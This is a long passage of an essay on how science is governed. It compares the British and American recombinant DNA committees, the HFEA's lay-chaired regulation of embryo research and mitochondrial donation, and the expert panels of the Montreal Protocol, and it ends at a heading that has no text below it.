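In November 1978 GMAG published a new way to judge the risk of experiments. Until then both countries had assumed that DNA from animals closer to humans was more dangerous. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist at Cambridge in England, had doubted this since 1975, and proposed asking what would have to happen for an altered organism to hurt someone. Scientists would estimate the chance that escaped bacteria would get into a human body (access), the chance that the foreign gene would make its protein there (expression), and the chance that the protein would do harm (damage).

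Harm requires access, expression and damage. If each had a one in 1,000 chance, given that the earlier steps had occurred, the overall chance would be one in a billion. The method also showed where precautions might help. Someone who only wanted copies of a gene for study could make expression very unlikely and work under lighter restrictions, but a company that wanted bacteria to produce a protein could not, because it needed the gene to be expressed.

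GMAG asked only for rough orders of magnitude, because nobody had precise figures. When *Nature* examined the scheme, it found that people gave very different estimates for the same experiments but ranked the experiments in much the same order. The scores were therefore better for deciding which experiments needed the most care than for measuring the danger of any one experiment. GMAG ran the scheme alongside the old rules before adopting it. The scheme was probably the best idea either committee produced, but it came from a molecular biologist, not from the members Britain had added to the usual experts.

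### Which committee did better?

The Americans published working rules first, in June 1976, six months before GMAG's first meeting. After that the British were quicker to adapt. GMAG reviewed proposals one at a time and could change its practice with each, while American scientists waited until January 1979 for revised guidelines. Even the British drug companies' association and the chemical firm ICI, which both wanted to replace GMAG, acknowledged that it answered quickly. However, a committee made up only of scientists could also have reviewed proposals one at a time. NIH had considered case-by-case review but decided that the United States had too many laboratories for it.

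British rules required more physical containment than the American ones, which let scientists rely more on weakened bacteria, but the British banned nothing outright. Which country had the stricter rules changed over time. In 1978 Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist who had served on the RAC, came back from a meeting in Milan and complained that American biologists could no longer keep up with Europe. The next spring, after NIH had relaxed its rules, Sir John Kendrew accused American visitors to a conference in Kent of trying to "steam roller" the British into getting rid of theirs.

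Russell considers GMAG more legitimate than the RAC. Scientists who did recombinant DNA research dominated the RAC at first, which made it look self-serving, and its critics took their case to Congress, the courts and city councils. In Britain, the unions' support made the debate calmer. Russell also sees the RAC's later recruitment of non-scientists as a tribute to the British model.

The Americans were far more open than the British. Ten reporters attended the RAC's first meeting, and NIH published more than 4,000 pages of documents on the subject between 1976 and 1978. GMAG's members had to sign the Official Secrets Act. The historian Susan Wright, whom Russell quotes, wrote that "not even an illusion of openness" characterised the British committees. Russell accepts that more open discussion would have helped but still rates the British arrangement highly. Wright's criticism makes his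 main evidence harder to interpret, because the public may have been quiet because it trusted GMAG or because it did not know what GMAG was doing.

Wright also puts more weight on power than on the design of committees. In her account, the unions' presence made British policy different between 1976 and 1978, but pressure from industry and fear of foreign competition then overcame the unions' doubts, and the two countries' policies converged. Russell similarly reports that whenever one country relaxed a rule, scientists and companies elsewhere demanded the same.

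The comparison is therefore a weak natural experiment. Britain had a smaller research community, stronger unions and a workplace safety law that covered private laboratories, any of which could explain GMAG's better relations with the public. The two committees also influenced each other. Brenner helped persuade the RAC to be cautious in December 1975, three years before GMAG published his scoring scheme. The comparison supports the modest claim that lay members made the rules easier to accept without slowing the committee, but gives much less support to the view that they improved the technical decisions.

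### From bacteria to patients

GMAG lost much of its purpose as the alarm faded, and by 1984 the British government was reconsidering its future. The RAC, however, began to oversee gene therapy. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had put genetically altered bone marrow into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the approval that NIH required. The treatment neither harmed the patients nor helped them much, but Cline resigned as head of his division and NIH restricted his funding. In 1982 a presidential commission on bioethics suggested that a broader RAC might review such treatments. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a later history, describes how the committee took this on in 1983 and 1984.

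An interdisciplinary working group under Walters wrote "Points to Consider", which the RAC issued in 1985. It contained more than 100 questions for researchers about the science and ethics of a proposed trial. It was ready well before the first application, whereas the other bodies in this history mostly began work after an accident or a public alarm. In 1988 the committee approved its first study, which used a gene only as a marker. The approval was delayed because the researchers were reluctant to hand over safety data they hoped to publish. The first authorised attempt at treatment followed in 1990.

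Applications then multiplied, and many were similar. Researchers also needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, and from committees at their own institutions. In July 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the RAC. After public objections, including from the American Society for Microbiology, NIH kept the committee but took away its power to approve individual trials. A revised plan in the Federal Register (1996) proposed cutting it from 25 members to 15. The RAC could still discuss new kinds of trial in public, whereas the FDA considered applications in private.

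In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The trial was for an inherited disorder that prevents the body from clearing ammonia properly, but Gelsinger was relatively healthy. Investigators found that researchers had failed to report serious side effects properly, that some of them had conflicts of interest, and that the FDA had not shared information adequately with NIH and the RAC.

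These findings show that a broad committee can't notice a danger if nobody tells it about the evidence, but not that a vote by the RAC, which had lost power two years earlier, would have saved Gelsinger. NIH and the FDA afterwards agreed to coordinate their reports of side effects, and in 2004 NIH opened a public database of gene therapy trials. From 2000, the RAC also gave its advice before the local committees decided, so that they could use it.

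By 2014 the RAC was choosing only about a fifth of proposed trials for public review. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) recommended restricting review much further. Under its proposal, the RAC would review a trial only if other regulators could not do so adequately and the trial also involved a new method of delivering genes to people, an untested way of checking safety beforehand, or little-known toxic effects. NIH's director could still have other trials reviewed if they raised serious social or ethical concerns.

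Gostin, Altevogt and Pope (2014), in *Future Oversight of Recombinant DNA Research*, defended this advice. They credited the RAC with winning public trust when the field was deeply controversial, but thought its reviews of individual trials now rarely added enough to justify the delay. They wanted NIH to consider a committee that could examine any risky new technology in medicine, with the RAC's public discussions as one possible model. That would preserve the most distinctive part of the RAC's work, though the case for public discussion is weaker if the only aim is to recheck a familiar treatment.

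### Why were there no disasters?

No known epidemic or other disaster has come from recombinant DNA work in a laboratory. Sinsheimer wrote in 1976 that a clean record would owe "far more to good fortune than to human wisdom". Supporters of the committees might credit the precautions instead. The evidence best fits a third explanation, that the original hazards were much smaller than biologists had feared.

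Both countries relaxed their containment rules substantially around 1980, and the research grew rapidly without the outbreaks that people had imagined. If strict containment had been preventing serious harm, relaxing it should have caused at least some. Scientists also broke the rules in 1977, when a team in San Francisco used a plasmid before NIH had certified it, and in 1980, when a laboratory in San Diego worked with a forbidden virus. Neither episode caused a known injury, and NIH later changed the guidelines to allow such work. Two violations prove little on their own, but they also suggest that strict containment was not preventing serious harm. In Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*, a British minister reported a growing consensus that the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared".

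Some of the reassurance was premature. After a workshop on the risks at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, a participant's letter exaggerated how far the scientists there had agreed, and opponents of legislation used it effectively. Roy Curtiss, an early advocate of caution, had better grounds for reassurance. He had changed his mind before the workshop because of his own laboratory's work on weakened strains of *E. coli*.

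A different mix of scientists might have reached this view sooner. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the first American rules had not consulted experts on infection, who knew that the laboratory strain was very unlikely to start an epidemic. The critics of 1975 had asked for people with much the same knowledge, but they expected it to lead to stricter rules. The committee's lack of expertise about consequences seems to have made it overestimate a risk. Yet GMAG had medical experts from the start and still demanded more physical containment than the Americans did.

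Fredrickson writes in his memoir that the early rules made it harder to do the experiments that would have measured the risk, and that the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-security facility that soon became obsolete. Walters estimates that the rules delayed research by two or three years at most. He helped to run the system, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but he reasonably defends it on the grounds that nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the danger. Scientists could lift a restriction later, but they might not have been able to recall an organism that had begun to spread.

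## Human embryo research: a British regulator with a lay chair

Britain's committee on genetic manipulation could only advise on experiments, and officials could ask an awkward lay member to stand down. Parliament went much further when it regulated research on human embryos. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created a licensing body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and made it a crime to do this research without permission. The Act also fixed the balance between insiders and outsiders on the HFEA and barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing it. The HFEA started work in 1991 and still regulates Britain's fertility clinics and embryo laboratories.

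### The Warnock Committee

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in northern England in 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and place one or more of the resulting embryos in the womb. To improve the technique, researchers had to experiment on embryos that would never become babies, and no country had a law on such experiments.

In 1982 the British government asked the Oxford philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. The most senior scientist was Anne McLaren, a biologist who studied early development. She joined only because the government's first choice could not. The sociologist Franklin reconstructed the members' discussions in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, using files she found in a government store in 2016.

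The members agreed early on that when life begins was a matter of belief as much as science, so they asked instead how much protection an embryo should have. On 9 November 1983 they spent a whole day on embryo experiments, starting with a count of the letters that the inquiry, ministers and MPs had received. Eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. Warnock had told her staff privately that she could find no objection to such experiments at any stage. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, thought Warnock nevertheless recognised that public feeling required controls and probably a time limit.

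### McLaren's landmarks and Warnock's calendar

McLaren described early development to the committee as a series of landmarks. A fertilised egg divides into a ball of cells, most of which will form the placenta and membranes. The embryo starts to implant in the womb after five or six days and finishes after 11 or 12. At about 14 days, a line called the primitive streak begins to form on the small disc of cells that will develop into the fetus. The disc may produce one streak, no streak or, unusually, two, which can lead to identical twins. Before this stage, nobody can tell whether the embryo will become one individual, two or none.

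The committee's staff had listed limits of five to six, 11 to 12 and 14 days, and an inspector at the Home Office had suggested 20. The staff also warned that some proposed limits were based only on how long laboratories could keep an embryo alive, so a technical advance could remove the reason for them. McLaren's landmarks provided a reason for a limit that would still hold if equipment improved.

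Warnock wanted a limit that anyone could check on a calendar. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14". If the law depended on a developmental landmark alone, another scientist might propose a more important one, or claim that a particular embryo was developing late. In December the committee chose 14 days and added a reference to the primitive streak.

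Warnock understood what sort of rule people who disagreed might accept, but she needed McLaren's account of what changes at two weeks to explain why the limit should be 14 days and not 10 or 20. McLaren's argument also needed Warnock's, because biology could not settle whether it was acceptable to destroy an embryo the day before that limit. Croft later called the justification "a bit tortuous", since an embryo does not become special at any one point. She thought most members had accepted that they had to draw a line somewhere and that 14 days was as good as any.

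The evidence for this exchange has gaps. McLaren's discussion paper is missing, the minutes seldom record who said what, and Warnock and Croft did not give their fullest accounts until 2008. But Croft wrote a memo within days of the November meeting, in which she called the meeting the most constructive so far and noted that all but one of those present had contributed.

Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos and another four opposed only the creation of embryos for research, so nine supported the recommendation to allow embryos to be created for research. In February 1985, eight months after the committee reported, the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, but the bill later ran out of time. McLaren and Warnock lobbied almost constantly for the next five years, and the report gave supporters of research a compromise to defend.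 In April 1990, with far more MPs voting, the Commons supported research by 364 to 193.

### What the 1990 Act requires

The Act bars three groups from serving as chair or deputy chair of the HFEA: current and former doctors, people who have worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, and people who have taken a direct part in commissioning or funding research on them. At least one-third but fewer than half of the other members must come from these groups. Ministers must therefore include insiders, but not enough of them to outvote everyone else.

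Ruth Deech, an academic lawyer who chaired the HFEA from 1994 to 2002, described the job to the House of Lords in June 2026. According to Hansard, she had warned her recruiters that her school did not even teach the "facts of life". This did not matter, because the chair's task was to explain the science and its ethical problems to the public in plain language. Her fellow members included a bishop, a rabbi and an actress.

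Anyone who creates, keeps or uses a human embryo outside the body needs a licence. The HFEA inspects clinics and laboratories, and can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. Researchers must show that their project serves a purpose listed in the Act and that they need human embryos to carry it out. The HFEA cannot license anyone to keep an embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. Parliament sets the outer limits, and the HFEA judges individual cases within them.

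A licence granted in 2016 shows how narrow permission can be. Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, wanted to switch off genes in embryos to learn which genes they need to develop. Wiener Zeitung's *Embryonen-Manipulation erlaubt* reported that her team would use embryos donated by couples who no longer needed them and stop the experiments after seven days, when an embryo has about 250 cells. The team was not allowed to place the embryos in a womb, and a separate ethics committee had to approve the work before it began.

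### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that release energy from food. They carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers, and faults in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. Doctors in Newcastle developed a way for affected women to have healthy children who are genetically related to them. They fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm. They then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg. The child gets nearly all its genes from its parents but almost all its mitochondria from the donor.

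British law banned doctors from implanting an embryo altered in this way, but a 2008 amendment allowed ministers to propose an exception for mitochondrial disease. The HFEA first asked a panel of scientists whether the technique was safe enough. The panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014 that it had found no evidence that the technique was unsafe, but it asked for more experiments. The HFEA also ran a public consultation in 2012, with workshops, a survey and open meetings, and told ministers the next year that people broadly supported the treatment if it was strictly regulated.

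Parliament then approved the exception in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons and 280 to 48 in the Lords. Each clinic still needed a licence before it could start, and an HFEA committee had to agree that each patient's children would be at significant risk of serious disease. The scientific panel reported again in 2016 and advised cautious use, and the Newcastle clinic received its licence in March 2017. The HFEA went on monitoring the work. Its *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) record that the clinic had given the HFEA's scientific advisory committee an update that October.

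In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported its first results. Of 22 women who started the treatment, seven had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins, and another was pregnant. The team could not detect the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA in the blood of five newborns. In the other three it made up between 5 and 16 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA, well below the level that usually causes disease. Some can carry over because a few of the mother's mitochondria move with her nuclear DNA. All eight children were developing normally. Two had had health problems, one a disturbed heart rhythm and the other a form of epilepsy, but both problems responded to treatment or cleared up.

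These results are encouraging, but eight young children are not enough to show that the treatment is safe in the long term, and the proportion of faulty DNA could rise as they grow. The process was also slow. Ten years passed between the vote and the reported births, and some women probably became too old for treatment while they waited. But the panel's requests led to experiments that doctors would otherwise have had less reason to do, and elected politicians made the decision to alter what children inherit after a public debate. The HFEA also kept the two kinds of question partly separate by having specialists judge safety and a much wider group consider whether to go ahead.

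### The American comparison

In the United States, a federal ethics board of doctors, lawyers and ethicists had reached the same limit before Britain, concluding in 1979 that research on embryos was acceptable up to 14 days. The government let the board lapse the next year and never acted on its advice. Since similar groups had given similar advice in both countries, the later difference between them had more to do with how their governments responded.

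No American federal body licenses embryo research. Since 1996 Congress has banned federal money for research that destroys embryos, but federal law sets no time limit on privately funded work, and state laws vary widely. Some American rules are stricter than British ones. In December 2015 Congress stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to implant genetically altered embryos, which rules out mitochondrial donation. Deech's description of the United States as the "Wild West" of fertility treatment is therefore too simple.

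Despite the ban, a New York doctor, John Zhang, announced in 2016 the birth of a boy after a similar procedure. His team had made the embryo in New York and implanted it in Mexico. The parents declined further tests of the boy's mitochondria unless he needed them medically, so doctors learned little about the long-term effects. The first British birth came later, but Britain's programme included planned follow-up and a record of who had approved each case.

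The political scientists Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, cited by Franklin, found that contested embryo research had gone ahead more smoothly in Britain than in Germany or the United States. They thought extensive public consultation might be the reason. But abortion divides American politics much more deeply than British politics, and a British government with a majority can pass a national law far more easily than a president can. No comparison separates the effect of the HFEA's lay chair from the effects of these differences.

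Evidence about physical safety is also mixed. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023) credited the regulator with reducing twin and triplet births after IVF, which are riskier for mothers and babies. The HFEA had revised its code of practice and worked with medical bodies to convince doctors and patients that transferring several embryos did little to raise birth rates. But American clinics also greatly reduced multiple births, with guidance from their professional societies and no equivalent regulator.

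### A moral danger more than a physical one

The HFEA's record is weak evidence about whether a lay chair would help to prevent a reactor accident, because embryo research cannot cause a disaster like a meltdown or an epidemic. Most opponents of the research believed that it was wrong in itself or feared that it would lead to worse things, such as parents choosing their children's traits. The case for including outsiders is unusually strong here because scientific training gives nobody special authority over the moral status of an embryo. A rule on such a question also succeeds partly by being acceptable to people who disagree, but public acceptance does not make a reactor safe.

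The 14-day limit was also easy to follow because, until recently, no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive that long, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, points out. For about 25 years the limit stopped almost nothing that scientists could do, so its long survival is weaker evidence of a successful compromise than it seems.

Mitochondrial donation is a better test because it put children at physical risk. The HFEA relied on specialists to judge the danger. Its lay members helped make the process legitimate, but nothing suggests they noticed a hazard the scientists had missed.

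### Too cautious, too permissive or out of date

In March 2005 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called the HFEA's approach too precautionary. It argued that regulators should have evidence of harm before they restrict research or treatment, and wanted Parliament to take more responsibility for ethical policy. Five of the committee's members refused to support the report. Requiring evidence suits risks that doctors can measure, such as multiple births, but it does not address the objection that destroying an embryo is itself the harm.

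Robert Winston, a pioneer of fertility medicine, has a more practical complaint. He told the Lords in 2026 that inspectors had called his laboratory the best they had ever visited, then gave it a terrible review the next year, although nothing they had praised had changed. He said a leading embryologist on his team gave up embryo research as a result. He called the HFEA "no longer fit for purpose" and wanted the government to regulate IVF like other medicine. This is one side of a dispute, but it suggests that a balanced board does not guarantee consistent inspections.

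Campaigners such as Right To Life UK think the law protects embryos too little. The HFEA's broad membership does not address their objection, because someone who believes all embryo research is wrong has little to contribute to a body whose job is to license it. The three members of Warnock's committee who opposed all such research were in the minority in 1984, and the HFEA has no power to reopen the question.

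Parliament gave the HFEA strong powers over embryos but much weaker ones over how companies sell treatment, and the HFEA says that the Act has fallen behind the fertility business. The HFEA's briefing *House of Lords debate* (2026) reports that patients now pay privately for 73 per cent of treatment and that many clinics belong to large commercial groups. The HFEA can suspend a clinic's licence, which may disrupt patients' treatment, but it cannot impose a fine. It has no authority over online companies, such as Apricity, that arrange treatment at licensed clinics. Apricity closed suddenly in December 2024. The HFEA also cannot stop clinics from selling extra treatments that it gives its worst rating, as long as they warn patients of the risks.

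Scientists have also unintentionally found ways around the Act's definitions. They can now grow models of early embryos from stem cells, and British law does not cover these models. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants Parliament to regulate them separately and ban anyone from implanting them. It opposes treating them as embryos, and says that a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted such research in Australia. Researchers are also trying to make eggs and sperm from other cells. Current law lets them study these eggs and sperm but not use them to produce a baby.

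### The 14-day limit in late 2026

The law now requires laboratories to destroy embryos at 14 days. Many scientists want to study the following two weeks, when little-understood problems may lead to miscarriage or congenital disorders. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its own fixed limit, and Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021) reported that the society now favoured reviewing longer experiments case by case. The Health Council of the Netherlands has recommended 28 days, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. The HFEA also wants a longer limit. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that supports the change, says the current rule discourages even projects that would finish shortly before day 14, because permission and funding are harder to get.

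The charity also cites two polls and a public dialogue, held between 2017 and 2023, in which people were open to an extension. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* reported that some participants in the dialogue worried that looser rules might lead to genetic engineering of humans. The polls and dialogue are a better guide to general opinion than letters like those the Warnock Committee received, since people with strong objections are more likely to write. But the questions were about a possible extension, and support might fall once Parliament debated a particular number of days.

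British law has not changed. The HFEA published its proposals for reforming the Act in November 2023, and its *Authority papers* (2026) record that the health department's chief scientific adviser accepted the need for reform. But in June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government had no time to legislate in the current session of Parliament. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics was due to publish a review of the 14-day rule in autumn 2026, drawing partly on a meeting of more than 100 members of the public. In early December its *Public dialogue* still presented the rule's future as an open question.

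On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Scientists could previously use only embryos left over from IVF, which were too old to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation. They must still stop research on an embryo at 14 days.

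## Ozone-depleting chemicals: three expert panels serving one treaty

The HFEA combines scientific and ethical judgement within one authority, whereas the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, divides its experts among three panels: atmospheric scientists, specialists in health and ecosystems, and industrial engineers. All three panels report to the same governments. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Many people call it the most successful environmental treaty, but they disagree about how much the panels contributed to that success.

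### A treaty with a built-in review

The ozone layer lies roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up and absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in aerosol sprays, refrigerators and foams, could drift up to this layer, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British researchers reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Governments were still not certain of its cause when they signed the treaty two years later, and the first controls were modest. Developed countries agreed to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, a group of fire-fighting chemicals.

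The negotiators expected to revise these limits. Article 6 requires the parties (the countries that have joined) to review the controls at least every four years from 1990. They must use scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and convene expert panels at least a year before each review. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes two ways the parties can then change the rules. An amendment can add new chemicals, but it needs ratification by a certain number of countries. An adjustment tightens the schedule for a chemical already on the list and takes effect automatically. So if engineers found that industry could phase out a chemical faster, the parties could bring its deadline forward without waiting for dozens of parliaments to ratify the change.

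### What each panel does

The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and the gases that damage it. Hundreds of scientists write and review each edition of its report, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the US government's atmospheric agency. NOAA's timetable for the 2026 edition included outside reviews in April and a July meeting in Geneva, where the panel reviewed the summary. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops, ecosystems and materials.

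The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel asks whether the world could do without a chemical, how soon and at what cost. It has 19 members and five technical options committees, which cover fire suppression, foams, refrigeration, methyl bromide, and medical and chemical uses. More than 150 volunteers serve on the panel and its committees. Many of them work for companies that make or use the chemicals or their substitutes, because few other people know whether a substitute works.

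The technology panel has most of the technical expertise, and the other two have most of the consequence expertise. In 1976 the two American committees on recombinant DNA also advised separately, and each missed what the other knew. Separation probably does less harm among the ozone panels because their problem is easier to divide. A refrigeration engineer can judge whether a fridge will run on another gas without understanding polar chemistry, and an atmospheric chemist mainly needs to know how many tonnes of it will escape. The panels consult one another on questions that overlap, such as how toxic a breakdown product of some substitutes is.

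### From a finding to a rule

The first panels reported in 1989. The engineers had gone through the uses of each chemical and asked whether people could leak less of it, recycle it or replace it. They concluded that the world could cut the five original CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end the use of these CFCs in developed countries by 2000, added more chemicals to the list, and set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. In Copenhagen in 1992, after more assessments, they brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996.

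Electronics shows why the estimates kept improving. Manufacturers washed circuit boards in a solvent called CFC-113, and many thought nothing else would clean well enough. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small firm, Petroferm, announced a substitute made from citrus peel. Other companies then found ways to solder boards so that they needed no washing. Engineers on the solvents committee could try such methods in their own factories and tell the other members the results.

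A government that still wanted new supplies after a deadline had to apply for each use, and the burden of proof was on the user. The relevant committee asked whether the use was necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society, whether a feasible alternative existed, and whether recycled stocks would be enough. The technology panel then recommended an amount, and the parties decided. The main exemption was for CFCs in asthma inhalers, and the parties reduced it as companies brought other inhalers to market.

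### Halons: counting where the gas went

Tonne for tonne, halon 1301 destroys about ten times as much ozone as the most common CFCs. But it puts out fires without ruining computers or poisoning the people in the room, so armed forces, airlines and telephone companies valued it highly. In 1987 halons looked like the hardest of the listed chemicals to give up.

The fire-protection specialists on the halons committee came to a different view after examining where the gas went. Very little of it put out fires, and most escaped during equipment tests and training or through leaks and accidental discharges. Engineers could test a system by using a fan to measure how airtight the room was, instead of filling it with halon. Cylinders already in buildings and vehicles also held a large stock of halon, known as the bank, which owners could recycle for the few uses that had no substitute. Developed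 countries stopped making halons at the start of 1994, two years before they stopped making CFCs. The parties decided they needed no exemptions for new production that year because the bank would be enough.

More than thirty years later, the halon bank is running down. Aircraft engines and cargo compartments still depend on halon 1301, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports, and aircraft designs now in production will need it for at least another 50 years. The committee expects supplies to run out in 2035, give or take four years. The phase-out succeeded, but aviation still lacks a substitute despite having had decades to find one. One possible substitute, 2-BTP, may fall under new restrictions on PFAS, a large family of fluorine compounds, some of which are toxic and very persistent. The aviation industry will not commit to it until the rules are clear. The committee has suggested that the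 parties reconsider how they handle requests for new halon.

### Methyl bromide: experts with a stake in the answer

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before they plant crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Exporters also use it to treat grain, timber and other goods. The parties added it to the treaty in 1992 and later told developed countries to stop using it by 2005, except for critical uses. The phase-out does not cover quarantine and pre-shipment treatments.

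Substitutes were harder to judge than those for halons, because a treatment that works on one crop, soil and climate may fail on another. The test for an exemption was also easier to argue about, because a government had to show that it had no feasible alternative and that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 covering more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991.

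Some members of the methyl bromide committee worked for makers and users of the fumigant, and critics doubted they could judge the alternatives fairly. In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), the sociologist Brian Gareau argued that protecting growers, above all California's strawberry growers, from economic loss had come to outweigh caution about the ozone layer. In 2004 the parties tightened the committee's working procedures, including its rules on disclosing interests.

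Members of the other committees had commercial interests too, but many of their employers stood to gain from substitutes or knew they would have to adopt them anyway. Strawberry growers had much less to gain. Readers can learn about bias from disclosures, but disclosures don't provide neutral experts who know as much about soil pests.

Staying neutral is still difficult. In July 2026, answering a question from the United States, the technology panel admitted possible bias in asking its own committees whether they needed restructuring. At the same meeting, its members told governments that the public wrongly treats all PFAS as dangerous, and called for more consistent regulation. They also insisted that the panel is always "policy neutral". But how far countries should align their regulations is a policy question, even if the members are right about the chemistry.

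Even so, the committee reported that the methyl bromide phase-out had eliminated 62,000 tonnes of use worldwide. But the amount in the atmosphere has stopped falling, because exporters and importers still use the gas for quarantine and shipment although effective, safer alternatives exist. New Zealand and China have cut their use sharply over the past decade, while India and Pakistan have increased theirs. Ozone Secretariat documents show that in 2024 the committee was still reviewing applications for critical uses.

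### Tracing the missing CFC-11

Every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as it had before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a northern source. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 rose together with other industrial gases in ways that pointed to eastern Asia.

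That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies had told its investigators they used CFC-11 to make foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with computer models of the winds to work out where the polluted air had come from. They attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Specialists working for the technology panel judged that leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not explain the rise and that somebody had probably resumed production. After the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

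This case is good evidence that several kinds of expertise can catch what one would miss. The atmospheric chemists could measure the excess gas but could not identify the product it came from. The campaigners found factories but could not tell how much gas they released, and the engineers knew which uses could account for so much of it. However, these groups did not need to sit on the same committee, and some of the most useful people were not on any of the panels.

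The discovery also depended on having instruments downwind. In November 2026 the parties discussed new monitoring stations, mostly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them. The parties face a similar problem with HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls. Scientists find more of it in the air than governments' reported emissions can account for. That month the parties asked for further analysis and encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily.

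### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Recovery is slow because the chemicals last for decades. The most recent full assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization, reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by around a third since about 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole. The panel has issued the executive summary of its 2026 assessment, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

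The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole's ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, over a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, averaging 25 million square kilometres at its peak. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman estimates that the hole could have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been as common as in 2000.

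The treaty's parties never limited ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals, and a 2026 study showed that this was a mistake in the treaty's design. Negotiators had assumed that only 0.5 per cent of this material would escape (Reimann, Western and colleagues, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, 2026). The study found that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026). Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would have been if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 per cent had escaped.

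Reimann and colleagues estimate that the extra emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. Recovery without them would then come in 2066, much later than WMO's estimate of 2040 for most of the world, so the two estimates probably define recovery differently. The size of the delay is therefore more informative than the date. The mistake concerned how chemical plants work, a technical matter, and the study team included both atmospheric scientists and Lambert Kuijpers, a refrigeration specialist who once co-chaired the technology panel. Governments have not yet closed the gap, and talks on feedstocks ended without agreement in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

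### Did the technology panel make the difference?

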